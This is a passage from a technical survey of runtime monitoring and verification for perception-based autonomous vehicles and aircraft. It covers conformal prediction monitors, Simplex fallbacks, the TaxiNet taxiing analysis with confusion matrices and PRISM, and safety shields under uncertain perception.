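But the method assumes that the monitor knows the car's state exactly up to the present. In a real car, the state comes from perception, so an error in the perceived distance would carry into the forecast. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that receives only images. A network estimates the safety margins from the images, and calibrating these estimates against the true values makes the allowance for error cover misread images too. The same calibration works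 for a whole family of requirements, so engineers can change the rules within that family without recalibrating. The guarantee held on a pedestrian-crossing benchmark and on recorded Waymo drives. These rules concern the recent past, such as whether the car has kept its distance over the last few seconds, so the monitor does not forecast.

Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability that these guarantees rely on. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) fixes the problem when an upper bound, ε, is known on the distance between the calibration conditions and the real ones. One measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With this measure, the monitor's allowance for error rises from roughly the (1 − δ) quantile of the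 calibration errors to roughly the (1 − δ + ε) quantile, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. In an example with a simulated aircraft, δ was 0.2 and ε was 0.142, so the allowance rose from about the 80th percentile to the 94th. The monitor that ignored the shift missed its 80% target, and the corrected one met it.

This correction fails once ε is as large as δ, because the allowance becomes infinite and the monitor can certify nothing. An engineer who accepts a 5% failure probability can therefore tolerate only a shift of less than 5%. ε is also hard to know. For a robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing 800 runs from each set of conditions, which requires plenty of data from the new conditions. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to drone swarms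 and acknowledge that engineers often don't know ε exactly. They treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious, so the guarantee then depends on a guess.

Another option is to keep adjusting the monitor after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) does this for robots that a neural network controls directly from images and instructions. Its monitor raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful episodes, compared with 8% to 23% for a monitor with fixed settings. Under compound drift, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. The monitor updates its threshold only after successful episodes. In one set of tests, it flagged 94% of failing episodes, while a version that updated after every episode flagged only 29%, apparently because it had adapted to failure as if it were normal.

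### How early the alarms come and how often they are false

Cheng and colleagues compared four monitors on Apollo in the CARLA driving simulator. They kept Apollo's full perception system, errors included, whereas many simulator studies give the driving software perfect information about its surroundings. Collisions occurred in 25 of the 100 highway test drives, in which other vehicles cut in, and in 92 of the 177 test drives through an intersection. Each monitor had to flag any frame within three seconds of a collision.

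Two of the monitors apply formulas to the positions and speeds that Apollo perceives. One uses the time to collision, and the other uses the safe distances from RSS. SelfOracle uses camera images. The team's own monitor, FusionMonitor, is a small neural network that takes in signals from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% or 1% of safe frames:

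| Monitor | Highway, 5% false alarms | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| RSS | 32% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| FusionMonitor | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |

The percentages in the table are the shares of dangerous frames that each monitor caught. At the 5% setting, when the monitors warned of a collision, FusionMonitor's warnings came an average of 2.3 seconds ahead on the highway and 2.5 seconds ahead at the intersection, compared with 1.1 and 1.7 seconds for SelfOracle. Cheng and colleagues then used the simulator to search for drives that FusionMonitor got wrong and retrained it on them, which raised the shares of dangerous frames it caught at the 5% setting to 54% and 78%.

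At ten frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several warnings in a row reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more collisions. When the researchers required ten, FusionMonitor detected 72% of the collisions at the intersection but only 35% on the highway.

Antonante and colleagues report much longer warnings from a narrower test, in which a deer crosses the road in front of the car. In ten runs under different light and weather conditions, their monitor raised no false alarms, and the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. The car was traveling at about 14 mph and needed about one second to stop. *ProbGuard* (2025), a predictive monitor that its developers also tested on Apollo, gave up to 38.7 seconds of warning in collision scenarios, depending on its threshold. Warning times mean little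 without false-alarm rates, because a monitor that sounded constantly would also have long warning times.

Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much braking, steering or lost speed each perception error in two driving datasets would cause. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds for a serious one. A car that stopped for every perception error would therefore stop mostly for errors that were not serious by this measure.

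### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is only useful if the vehicle can respond to it. In the Simplex pattern, a capable controller that is too complex to verify drives the vehicle until a switching rule hands control to a simpler one. The simpler controller might only brake to a stop in the lane, but engineers can prove it safe. They need to verify only that controller and the switching rule.

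The proof requires the fallback to be safe from the vehicle's state at the time of the switch. Verification produces a set of states from which the fallback is safe, and the switch must happen before the vehicle leaves that set. Braking, for example, is not a safe fallback if the obstacle is already too close or a truck is following just behind.

The fallback also needs enough time. For a car driving toward a stationary obstacle at a constant speed, the requirement is

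v·T ≥ v·τ + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, T is the warning time, τ is the delay before the brakes take effect, and b is the braking rate. The left side is the distance to the obstacle when the alarm sounds, and the right side is the distance the car needs to stop. Take FusionMonitor's average highway warning of 2.3 seconds, a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s (45 mph), the car has 46 m and needs about 43 m. At 30 m/s (67 mph), it has 69 m and needs 90 m. The same warning is barely sufficient in the first case and far too late in the second, and many warnings come later than the average. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that a three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

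If the rule for switching to the fallback uses perceived positions, the vehicle may never switch when perception misses a safety-critical object. A monitor that checks perception should therefore be able to trigger the fallback directly, and the fallback should rely on perception as little as possible.

A monitor can also respond without switching controllers. A shield would leave the main controller in charge, while *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the perceived state before the controller uses it. Across 33 track-driving scenarios, this correction made the vehicle 2.8% slower on average than with perfect perception, so it interfered much less than an emergency stop would.

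### Shared blind spots

All of these monitors use the same sensors as the system they check, so they may fail at the same moments. This happened in one run of the deer experiment. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, which set off the alarm about seven seconds before the collision. The deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped while the car was still driving toward the deer. The alarm resumed only when the deer came back into the radar's view.

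The results from Cheng and colleagues support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The two monitors that relied entirely on the positions and speeds Apollo perceived did worst at the intersection. Perception errors may be part of the reason, but the researchers also suggest that a formula may fail to distinguish safe scenes from dangerous ones just before another car cuts in.

One reply, which is also the argument for majority voting, is that the sensors fail in different ways, and the radar did find the deer. This helps only where their fields of view overlap. A monitor can also use earlier detections. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would account for the fact that an animal that has just left the radar's view is probably still there. Checks can also use information that the detectors discard, as Hallyburton and Pajic do when they compare relationships between vehicles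 whose boxes match. An out-of-distribution score might flag thick fog even if every detector misses the same pedestrian in it.

These replies show that the blind spots need not be identical, but not that the overlap is small. Suppose perception makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 hours and a monitor catches two-thirds of these mistakes, about the share of faults that Antonante and colleagues' best algorithm found. One mistake would still get through every 30,000 hours, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one every billion hours. The real figure could easily be worse, because the mistakes that get through are disproportionately those on which all the sensors agree, and comparing the same sensors in more ways would not catch them.

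## An aircraft that taxis by camera: computing system failure from perception error

Besides monitoring for individual perception errors at runtime, engineers can measure in advance how often a network makes each kind of error and calculate how often the whole system will fail as a result. Researchers have done this in detail for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along the centerline of a taxiway.

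A camera on the right wing photographs the pavement ahead, and TaxiNet estimates two errors from each image. The cross-track error is the airplane's distance from the centerline in meters, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the airplane's direction and the centerline. A controller turns the two estimates into a steering command, the airplane moves, and the camera takes the next image.

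For safety, Boeing requires the airplane to stay within 8 m of the centerline, because any farther would put it off the taxiway. Its heading must also stay within 35 degrees of the centerline's direction, because a pilot or controller would struggle to recover from a sharper angle.

### An earlier search for failures

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to look for taxiing failures. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the airplane's starting position and angle using VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions and checks each simulated run against a formal requirement. In each 30-second run, the airplane had to get within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first ten seconds and stay that close until the end. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the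 runway in 9.1%.

Some causes were easy to identify. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Its poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain because the images were bright. The team suspected the airplane's shadow, which enters the image shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

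Fremont and colleagues then reran the failures, but gave the controller the airplane's true position and heading. Every run met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. Retraining the network on more varied images, with extra ones of the situations it had handled badly, raised the success rate to 86% and cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.5%. The team says this is still far too unreliable for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for deployment.

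### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

A search of this kind finds failures and their causes, but it doesn't prove anything about runs that weren't simulated. A model checker could cover those runs if it had a formal model of the whole system. The controller and the airplane's movements are fairly easy to model, but the camera and the network are hard, because the same position on the taxiway can produce a huge number of different images and TaxiNet has 24 layers.

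Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore replaced the camera and the network with a probabilistic abstraction, a small table of error probabilities. They first divided the airplane's position into five bands, each 3.2 m wide (far left, left, center, right and far right). They then divided its heading into left, straight and right, with "straight" covering anything within about 12 degrees of the centerline. This gives 15 states, plus a failure state for each of the two limits.

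They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted its answers. This is the confusion matrix for heading:

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right (1,972 images) | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

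TaxiNet got the heading right for 70% of the images. It often output "left" when the airplane was heading straight, but rarely output "right." Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the cause. A similar matrix for position shows 62% accuracy, with the best results on the centerline, probably because most of the training images came from there.

The controller follows a short list of rules. If the airplane appears to be in the center, the controller steers opposite to the reported heading. If the airplane appears to be on the right, the controller turns left, unless the reported heading is already left, in which case it goes straight. The rules for the left side mirror these.

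The model of the airplane's movements is just as simple. An airplane that is heading straight and turns right moves one band to the right and is then heading right. If it next turns left, it straightens out in the same band. If it doesn't turn, it moves another band to the right, and if it turns right again, it exceeds the heading limit.

Together, the error rates, the controller and the movements form a Markov chain, a model that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Păsăreanu and colleagues gave the chain to PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, with queries such as

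P = ? [F (he = −1)]

The variable *he* is the heading, −1 marks a broken limit, and F means "eventually." The query returns the probability that the airplane breaks the heading limit within a chosen number of steps. The network's size does not affect the calculation, because the model includes only the table.

Another approach keeps the real network and replaces only the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model to generate images for each position, so that a verifier can analyze how the network responds to them. The resulting proof depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, which the paper measures on held-out images. Other researchers check, without using probabilities, whether the airplane stays safe under every perception error up to a certain size.

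### Two decisions worked out by hand

Suppose that the airplane is in the center and heading straight. According to the two matrices, TaxiNet reports its position as center with probability 0.842, right with 0.148 and left with 0.010. It reports the heading as straight with probability 0.675, left with 0.304 and right with 0.021. The model treats the two estimates as independent, so the probabilities of the controller's possible decisions are

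straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 ≈ 0.614

right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266

left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) ≈ 0.121

The controller correctly goes straight about 61% of the time. In some of these cases, two errors cancel out. For example, TaxiNet may estimate that the airplane is too far right but heading left, so the controller keeps it going straight.

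A wrong right turn puts the airplane in the right-hand band, heading right. A correct reading would now lead the controller to turn left and straighten out. The controller turns right again only if TaxiNet reports that the airplane is centered and heading left, or that it is on the left and not heading right:

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.037

The probability of two right turns in a row, which would break the heading limit, is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Two wrong left turns are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the risk. With perfect perception, the controller would never break either limit from any of the 15 states.

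Nearly all of this risk comes from one cell of the heading matrix, the 211 images in which the airplane was heading right and TaxiNet reported left. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network does not make "blatant" errors that confuse left and right, which is nearly true of position but not of heading. The calculation is useful partly because it identifies such errors. Halving those 211 errors would roughly halve the probability of breaking the heading limit within two decisions, while halving the 744 errors in which TaxiNet reported a right heading as straight would barely change it.

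Leaving the taxiway takes at least three decisions. In the most likely sequence, the controller wrongly turns right and then goes straight twice when it should turn left. These errors have probabilities of about 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172, so the sequence has a probability of about 0.9%. An airplane makes many more than three decisions while taxiing, so the total risk is higher. PRISM can analyze the chain over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

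The result depends on two independence assumptions, one of which is that errors in position and heading are independent. TaxiNet estimates both from the same image, so glare that spoils one estimate could easily spoil the other. Păsăreanu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model small, and they note that a single matrix for each combination of position and heading would avoid it.

The other assumption could matter more. The chain draws a new error at every step without regard to the previous image, but a shadow or a dirty lens may cause the same mistake several times in a row. In the extreme case, where the cause of the first wrong right turn always causes another, the probability of breaking the heading limit within two decisions would be about 27% instead of 1%.

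### Discarding images that the network is likely to misread

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard, which rejects an image when the network's estimate is probably wrong. To build it, they ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the neuron values in three late layers, along with whether the estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. A decision-tree algorithm then searched for combinations of neuron values that occurred only when the error exceeded one of these limits. One of the resulting rules has eight conditions and matched 755 images, all of which TaxiNet had misjudged.

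When an image matches one of the chosen rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it switches to a fail-safe state. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the check. On those images, heading accuracy was 76% instead of 70%, and position accuracy was 66% instead of 62%.

These modest improvements more than halve the chance that the airplane breaks the heading limit within two decisions, to about 0.4%. With the error rates for the images that passed, the probability of a wrong right turn falls from 0.266 to 0.237, and the probability of repeating it falls from 0.037 to 0.018. The guard removes many of the images in which TaxiNet mistakes a right heading for a left one, the error that matters most here.

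The model probably underestimates how often the airplane will stop. It gives every new image the same 82.1% chance of passing, whether or not the last one passed, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive images show nearly the same scene in the same light, so if one fails, the next probably will too. On a dark taxiway, the airplane could stop much more often than the model predicts.

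### Uncertainty in the error rates

The entries in a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of images. Only 398 of the 11,108 images show the airplane in the far-left band, for example, so the error rates for that band are much less certain than those for the center. To account for this uncertainty, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the whole system's failure probability from the counts. With the guard, the intervals were narrower and the failure probabilities lower.

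FACT is much slower than PRISM. Within a two-hour limit, it could not handle a horizon longer than four steps, during which the airplane moves only three times. Even that required leaving out every error that never occurred in the data. This is a little risky, since an error that did not occur in 2,101 images could still have a true rate of about 0.1%. In the one case where the team could run FACT both with and without those errors, the results were almost the same.

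Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead give every entry in the matrix its own interval, wide enough that all the true error rates lie inside their intervals with a chosen probability. They then plan for the worst rates the intervals allow and use the result to build a shield for TaxiNet and three other systems.

These intervals still describe an average over each band. The center band extends 1.6 m to either side of the line, and an airplane 1.5 m from the line is probably easier to mistake for one in the next band than an airplane exactly on the line. If the airplane tends to drift along the edge of a band, the average error rate for that band is lower than the airplane's actual error rate.

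In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues point out that the 2023 method ignores this variation. They fit a smooth curve to the network's detection rate, measure how much the curve changes within each band, and widen the interval by that amount. They prove that the result is conservative, assuming that the curve captures the real variation.

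They tested the idea on a simulated car that had to brake for a stationary obstacle, using a standard object detector, and compared the predictions with 500 simulated runs. When the model used error rates without intervals, its predictions never contained the car's true probability of staying safe. Adding intervals fixed this only when the bands were narrow. With the widened intervals, the predictions contained the true probability for every band width tested, but in a companion experiment the predicted range became very broad when the bands were wide.

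Narrower bands each contain fewer images, so their intervals are wider, and the model has more states to check. Peper and colleagues, who also give PRISM intervals instead of single error rates, tested a simulated agent that walks to a target, dividing the floor into squares of several sizes. When they halved the width of the squares, the guaranteed chance of success rose from 3.6% to 99.98%. The agent itself had not changed, so a low guarantee may reflect the model more than the system. The models also grow quickly, and even one that described a toy car by only its position and speed needed about 23,000 transitions.

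### Bright and dark taxiways

More images would narrow the intervals, but they would not help if they came from conditions unlike those the aircraft will meet. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis requires the 11,108 images to be representative of what the camera will see, and the distribution of images to stay fixed over time.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* by sorting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the airplane was centered and heading straight, TaxiNet reported this correctly for 964 bright images and reported a left heading for 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. The error that starts the two-decision failure above therefore occurred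 mostly in dark images.

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change in conditions, and a confusion matrix remains usable under only one of them. If engineers install a new controller that spends more time on the right side of the taxiway, the airplane visits some states more often than before, but the error rates in each state stay the same. The matrix remains usable under this control-based shift because each row describes a single true state. Methods that rely on exchangeability, such as conformal prediction, can lose their guarantee. Darkness causes the second kind, deployment shift, which changes the error rates and makes the matrix wrong.

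Watson and colleagues respond by building a separate matrix for each lighting condition. Their matrices cover position and heading together, so they don't need to treat the two estimates as independent. They define a scenario as one lighting condition that lasts for 20 time steps, and they use PRISM to summarize each scenario once. The summary has two parts. The list b gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and the table A gives the probability of moving from each starting state to each safe state by the end of the scenario. For two scenarios in a row, the failure probabilities are

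b₁ + A₁b₂

The airplane can fail during the first scenario, or it can survive the first, end up in some state, and fail from there during the second. Engineers can chain any number of scenarios by repeating this multiplication. Preparing the summaries for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds, after which combining them took almost no time. PRISM needed about 480 seconds to analyze a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly.

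The table shows the worst-case probability of failure when the airplane starts centered and heading straight at least 90% of the time:

| Lighting over 40 time steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Single matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The last row uses one matrix for bright and dark images together, as the 2023 study did. Its result is ten times too high for an airplane in good light and far too low for one that taxis entirely in the dark. Using a single matrix amounts to choosing the lighting at random at every time step, but real darkness persists from one step to the next. Separating the scenarios therefore also accounts for one cause of repeated errors, although the model still draws a new error at every step within a scenario.

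### A bound for any sequence of conditions

Nobody knows in advance how the light will change during a flight's time on the ground, so Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any order of scenarios. It requires a condition on the airplane's starting state with two properties. From any start that meets the condition, the probability of failure must be at most ε in every type of scenario. If the airplane survives the scenario, its new state must meet the condition again. The same reasoning then applies to the next scenario, so the probability of failure over k scenarios is at most

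1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

An automated solver can check whether a proposed condition has both properties. To find one, the team chooses a value of ε and proposes the set of all starting states from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε. If that condition doesn't pass the check, they try a higher ε.

For bright light alone, they proved the bound with ε = 0.01, which gives a probability of failure of at most 9.6% over ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, they used ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52% after two scenarios and 97% after ten, so it gives almost no assurance for a long taxi. (The 55.1% for two dark scenarios in the table above is higher than 52% because that calculation allows some starting positions that the bound excludes.)

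Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and that the probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the airplane model is so simple. The comparison between conditions is more reliable. It shows, for example, that improving the controller is unlikely to help much until TaxiNet works in the dark.

The method also works only for conditions that someone has thought of and collected images for. Dusk, for example, belongs to neither group. Bright conditions also vary. Fremont and colleagues found that the airplane's shadow caused TaxiNet to make errors on the clearest afternoons, and a matrix for bright conditions built mostly from morning images would miss these errors.

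### Testing the error rates in a new place

Before relying on a proof at a new airport, engineers could collect images there and check whether the old error rates still hold. To test this, Peper and colleagues start with no opinion about the error rates in the new environment and update on the new data to get a probability distribution over the possible rates. They then calculate how much of that distribution lies inside the intervals the proof used. If 75% does, they are 75% confident that the guarantee still applies.

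In Peper and colleagues' experiment with the simulated agent, the test gave between 65% and 78% for an unchanged environment and zero for ten environments in which they had added a constant error to the agent's estimates. The separation is clear, but the changes were large enough to cut the agent's success rate from 100% to at most about 50%. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not tell whether those should count as a violation.

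The test calculates a separate confidence for each state and reports the median, because some states have so little data that their confidence is low even when nothing has changed. But a median can hide a serious problem that affects only a few states. If a new airport made TaxiNet unreliable only when the airplane was in the far-right band, most states would still look normal and the median would barely move, even though mistakes in that band are the most likely to take the airplane off the taxiway. Reporting the lowest confidence would catch this, and it is the version the paper's theorem covers, but it would also reject many environments for lack of data.

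## Blocking unsafe actions when the aircraft's position is uncertain

A shield checks each action before the airplane takes it, so it might keep the airplane on the taxiway rather than only predict how often it will leave. When the controller proposes an action, the shield either allows it or substitutes one that it can show to be safe. As in the Simplex pattern, the main controller does not itself need a safety proof.

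### A shield that receives the true state

To build a shield, engineers need a model of how each action changes the state, including random effects such as wind. They can then calculate the risk of each action with probabilistic model checking, which PRISM implements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used this method for agents that learn by trial and error.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, William Scarbro, Calum Imrie and colleagues build a shield for a taxiing airplane with the same 15 states as the TaxiNet model. Their airplane carries out a command 90% of the time and does each of the other two actions 5% of the time. For every state s and action a, PRISM calculates a risk σ(s, a). This is the probability that the airplane fails within the next few steps if it takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. The shield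 permits the action if

σ(s, a) ≤ λ

where λ is the highest risk that the engineers accept. Suppose that the airplane is to the right of the centerline and heading right. Turning right again would break the heading limit at least 90% of the time, so the shield blocks that turn for any sensible λ.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues prove that an airplane that starts in a safe state and takes only permitted actions fails within n steps with probability at most

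1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The proof tracks the probability that remains in states where the shield still permits at least one action. Each permitted action preserves at least a fraction 1 − λ of that probability, so at least (1 − λ)ⁿ remains after n actions.

With λ = 0.1, the bound is 10% for one step, 65% for ten steps and 96% for 30 steps, so over 30 steps it rules out very little. A better proof could not tighten the bound in general, because some systems reach it exactly. The paper describes one with a single safe state, in which the only action fails with probability λ every time.

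A threshold strict enough to limit the risk over 30 steps to 5% would make the shield block every action. λ would have to be about 0.0017, or 0.17%, but every action in this model carries a risk of at least 0.5%. Even an airplane that tries to go straight turns by accident 10% of the time, and an airplane that has turned has at least a 5% chance of breaking the heading limit by accident on its next move.

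An agent is stuck when its shield blocks every action. Earlier shields avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state, so at least one action always passed. But the safest action may still be very dangerous, so this method gives no bound on the risk of a whole run. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues hold all actions to the same limit, which makes the bound possible but allows the agent to get stuck. Their theorem assumes the agent never gets stuck. The probability of getting stuck has no general bound, because they can construct a system in which a permitted action almost certainly leads to a stuck state.

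### What a wrong estimate does to the shield

The theorem also assumes the shield receives the true state. Suppose again that the airplane is right of the centerline and heading right, but TaxiNet reports that it is centered and heading left. In the reported state, a right turn would straighten the airplane and a left turn would break the heading limit. The shield therefore permits the right turn, which in the actual state will almost certainly break the limit, and blocks the left turn, which would straighten the airplane.

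A controller that uses the same estimate will also propose turning right, so the shield adds no protection. If the controller had worked out from earlier images that it should turn left, the shield would override it.

### Replacing the estimate with a set of states

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues give the shield a set of states that probably contains the true one. They produce the set with conformal prediction, which needs only the network's outputs and some calibration data (labeled images that the network did not see in training). They placed a small wheeled robot at random spots on a simulated taxiway and saved 5,500 camera images, each with the robot's true position and heading. They set aside 825 of the images (15%) for calibration.

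The calibration works the same way as for the monitor that forecasts a car's path, but it ranks a different kind of error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains a version in which an image's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true heading, so a high score means a bad mistake. With 825 images and an accepted error rate α of 0.05, the cutoff is the 785th lowest score. If that score is 0.92, the prediction set for a new image contains every heading with a probability of at least 0.08. For example, if the network gives 84% to straight, 11% to left and 5% to right, the set is {left, straight}.

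The set contains the true heading with probability at least 95% if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces large sets. A low target error rate can also make the sets large. With α = 0.005, the cutoff is the 822nd of the 825 scores, so it depends on the four images that the network misjudged most.

The shield then permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Suppose that the airplane appears to be in the far-right band, but the network's heading estimate is so uncertain that the set includes all three headings. If the airplane is heading left, a left turn would break the heading limit. If it is heading right, going straight would take it off the taxiway and a right turn would break the limit. No action is safe in every case, so the shield blocks all of them.

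To test the shield, the team measured how often the network produced each set for each true state, then used the resulting table in PRISM to analyze runs of up to 30 steps. They compared it with a shield that uses only the network's single best guess. The conformal shield generally failed less often. With 95% sets, it also completed more runs and rarely got stuck. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it failed even less often, but largely because it was very likely to get stuck first.

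### Why acting undermines the 95%

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues wanted to prove that, whenever the shield permits an action, the risk of that action in the true state is at most λ, with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee covers only single actions and assumes that perception is perfect from the next step onward.

The study does not establish the guarantee, which requires the calibration images to come from the same distribution as the images the shielded airplane will see. The study's images came from random positions. In use, the controller and the shield together determine where the airplane goes, and therefore which images the camera takes.

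For example, suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centerline but only 75% of the time near the edge. If one calibration image in six comes from near the edge, the average is 95%, as promised. If the shielded airplane spends half its time there, the average falls to 87%. A good controller would raise the average by keeping the airplane near the centerline, but the sets would still be wrong a quarter of the time near the edge, where the airplane has to pass before it leaves the taxiway.

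As a possible fix, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues propose running the shielded airplane in simulation, collecting new calibration images, rebuilding the shield and repeating, but they leave this to future work. Each new shield changes the distribution again, so the process might never settle.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar circular problem for a car that passes pedestrians. The car keeps a safety radius around each pedestrian's predicted path. A smaller radius lets the car drive differently, but the pedestrians react to the change, so the radius may no longer be right. In each round, the method recalibrates the radius on data from the current plan and adds a margin for the planned change. Suppose that pedestrians stayed within 1.2 m of their predicted paths, and that a path shifts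 by at most 0.5 m for each 1 m/s² by which the car changes its acceleration. If the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², the radius becomes 1.4 m. The guarantee then holds in every round, but only if engineers know a limit on how strongly people react.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors that change their own data, such as a lending rule that affects who later defaults. The sensitivity L measures how much the data distribution can shift for a given change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage and useful prediction sets in every environment with that sensitivity. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9. These results concern predictors that engineers retrain until they stabilize, so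 they apply to the taxiing loop only by analogy. They suggest that repeated recalibration works best when the feedback is weak.

If engineers know how the distribution changed, they can give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighting can in principle restore the guarantee for any data with a known probability density. The general calculation is impractically slow, and the paper's faster versions assume that the relationship between input and label stays the same. Taxiing can break that assumption, because a blurred image that fits both the center and the right-hand band is more likely to show the right-hand band if the airplane spends more time there. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) instead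 uses weights to reduce the loss of coverage when the data drift.

Weights are also hard to obtain for images. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of these methods to the difficulty of estimating such quantities, and starts from a controller that engineers already consider safe. Adaptive methods adjust the cutoff after each mistake and need no weights, but according to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), they generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for the controlled system.

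A simpler option is to calibrate separately for each true state. The coverage in each state would then hold however often the airplane visits it, as long as the images from that state come from the same distribution as the calibration images. This requires more data. Splitting 825 images evenly over 15 states gives 55 per state, which is enough for 95% sets, but 99% sets need at least 99 images per state and 99.5% sets need 199. With fewer images, there is no valid cutoff and the set must include every state.

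Engineers can also avoid the problem by testing the finished system on whole runs, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does. If 1,000 test runs from realistic starting states produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of runs are safe. The test runs already include the states that the controller visits. But the result applies only to that exact system, so engineers must repeat the tests after any change to the controller.

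### Tracking every belief that fits the data

Scarbro and Mangal base their shield on confidence intervals for the entries of the confusion matrix. These intervals remain usable when a new controller visits some states more often, and they are calculated with Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. If the network misreads 2 of 20 images, the 95% interval for its true error rate is about 1% to 32%. If it misreads 211 of 1,972, as TaxiNet did when it reported right headings as left, the interval is about 9% to 12%.

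All the intervals have to be right at once. TaxiNet's model has 16 states (including failure) and 16 possible reports, so its table has 256 entries. The simplest way to be 95% confident in the whole table is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the entries, which leaves each interval about a 0.02% chance of being wrong. Scarbro and Mangal use a 5% level in their main experiments. If that level applies to each entry separately, this method gives no assurance about the whole table.

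The shield combines the intervals with the airplane's past actions and the network's past reports. If the error rates were known exactly, it would keep a single belief, which gives a probability for each state, and update it after each action. It would first calculate how likely the action is to have taken the airplane to each state, then multiply each probability by the chance that the network would produce the latest report in that state, and finally rescale the results to add up to 1. Because the rates are known only as intervals, many beliefs fit the same history, and the shield has to allow for all of them.

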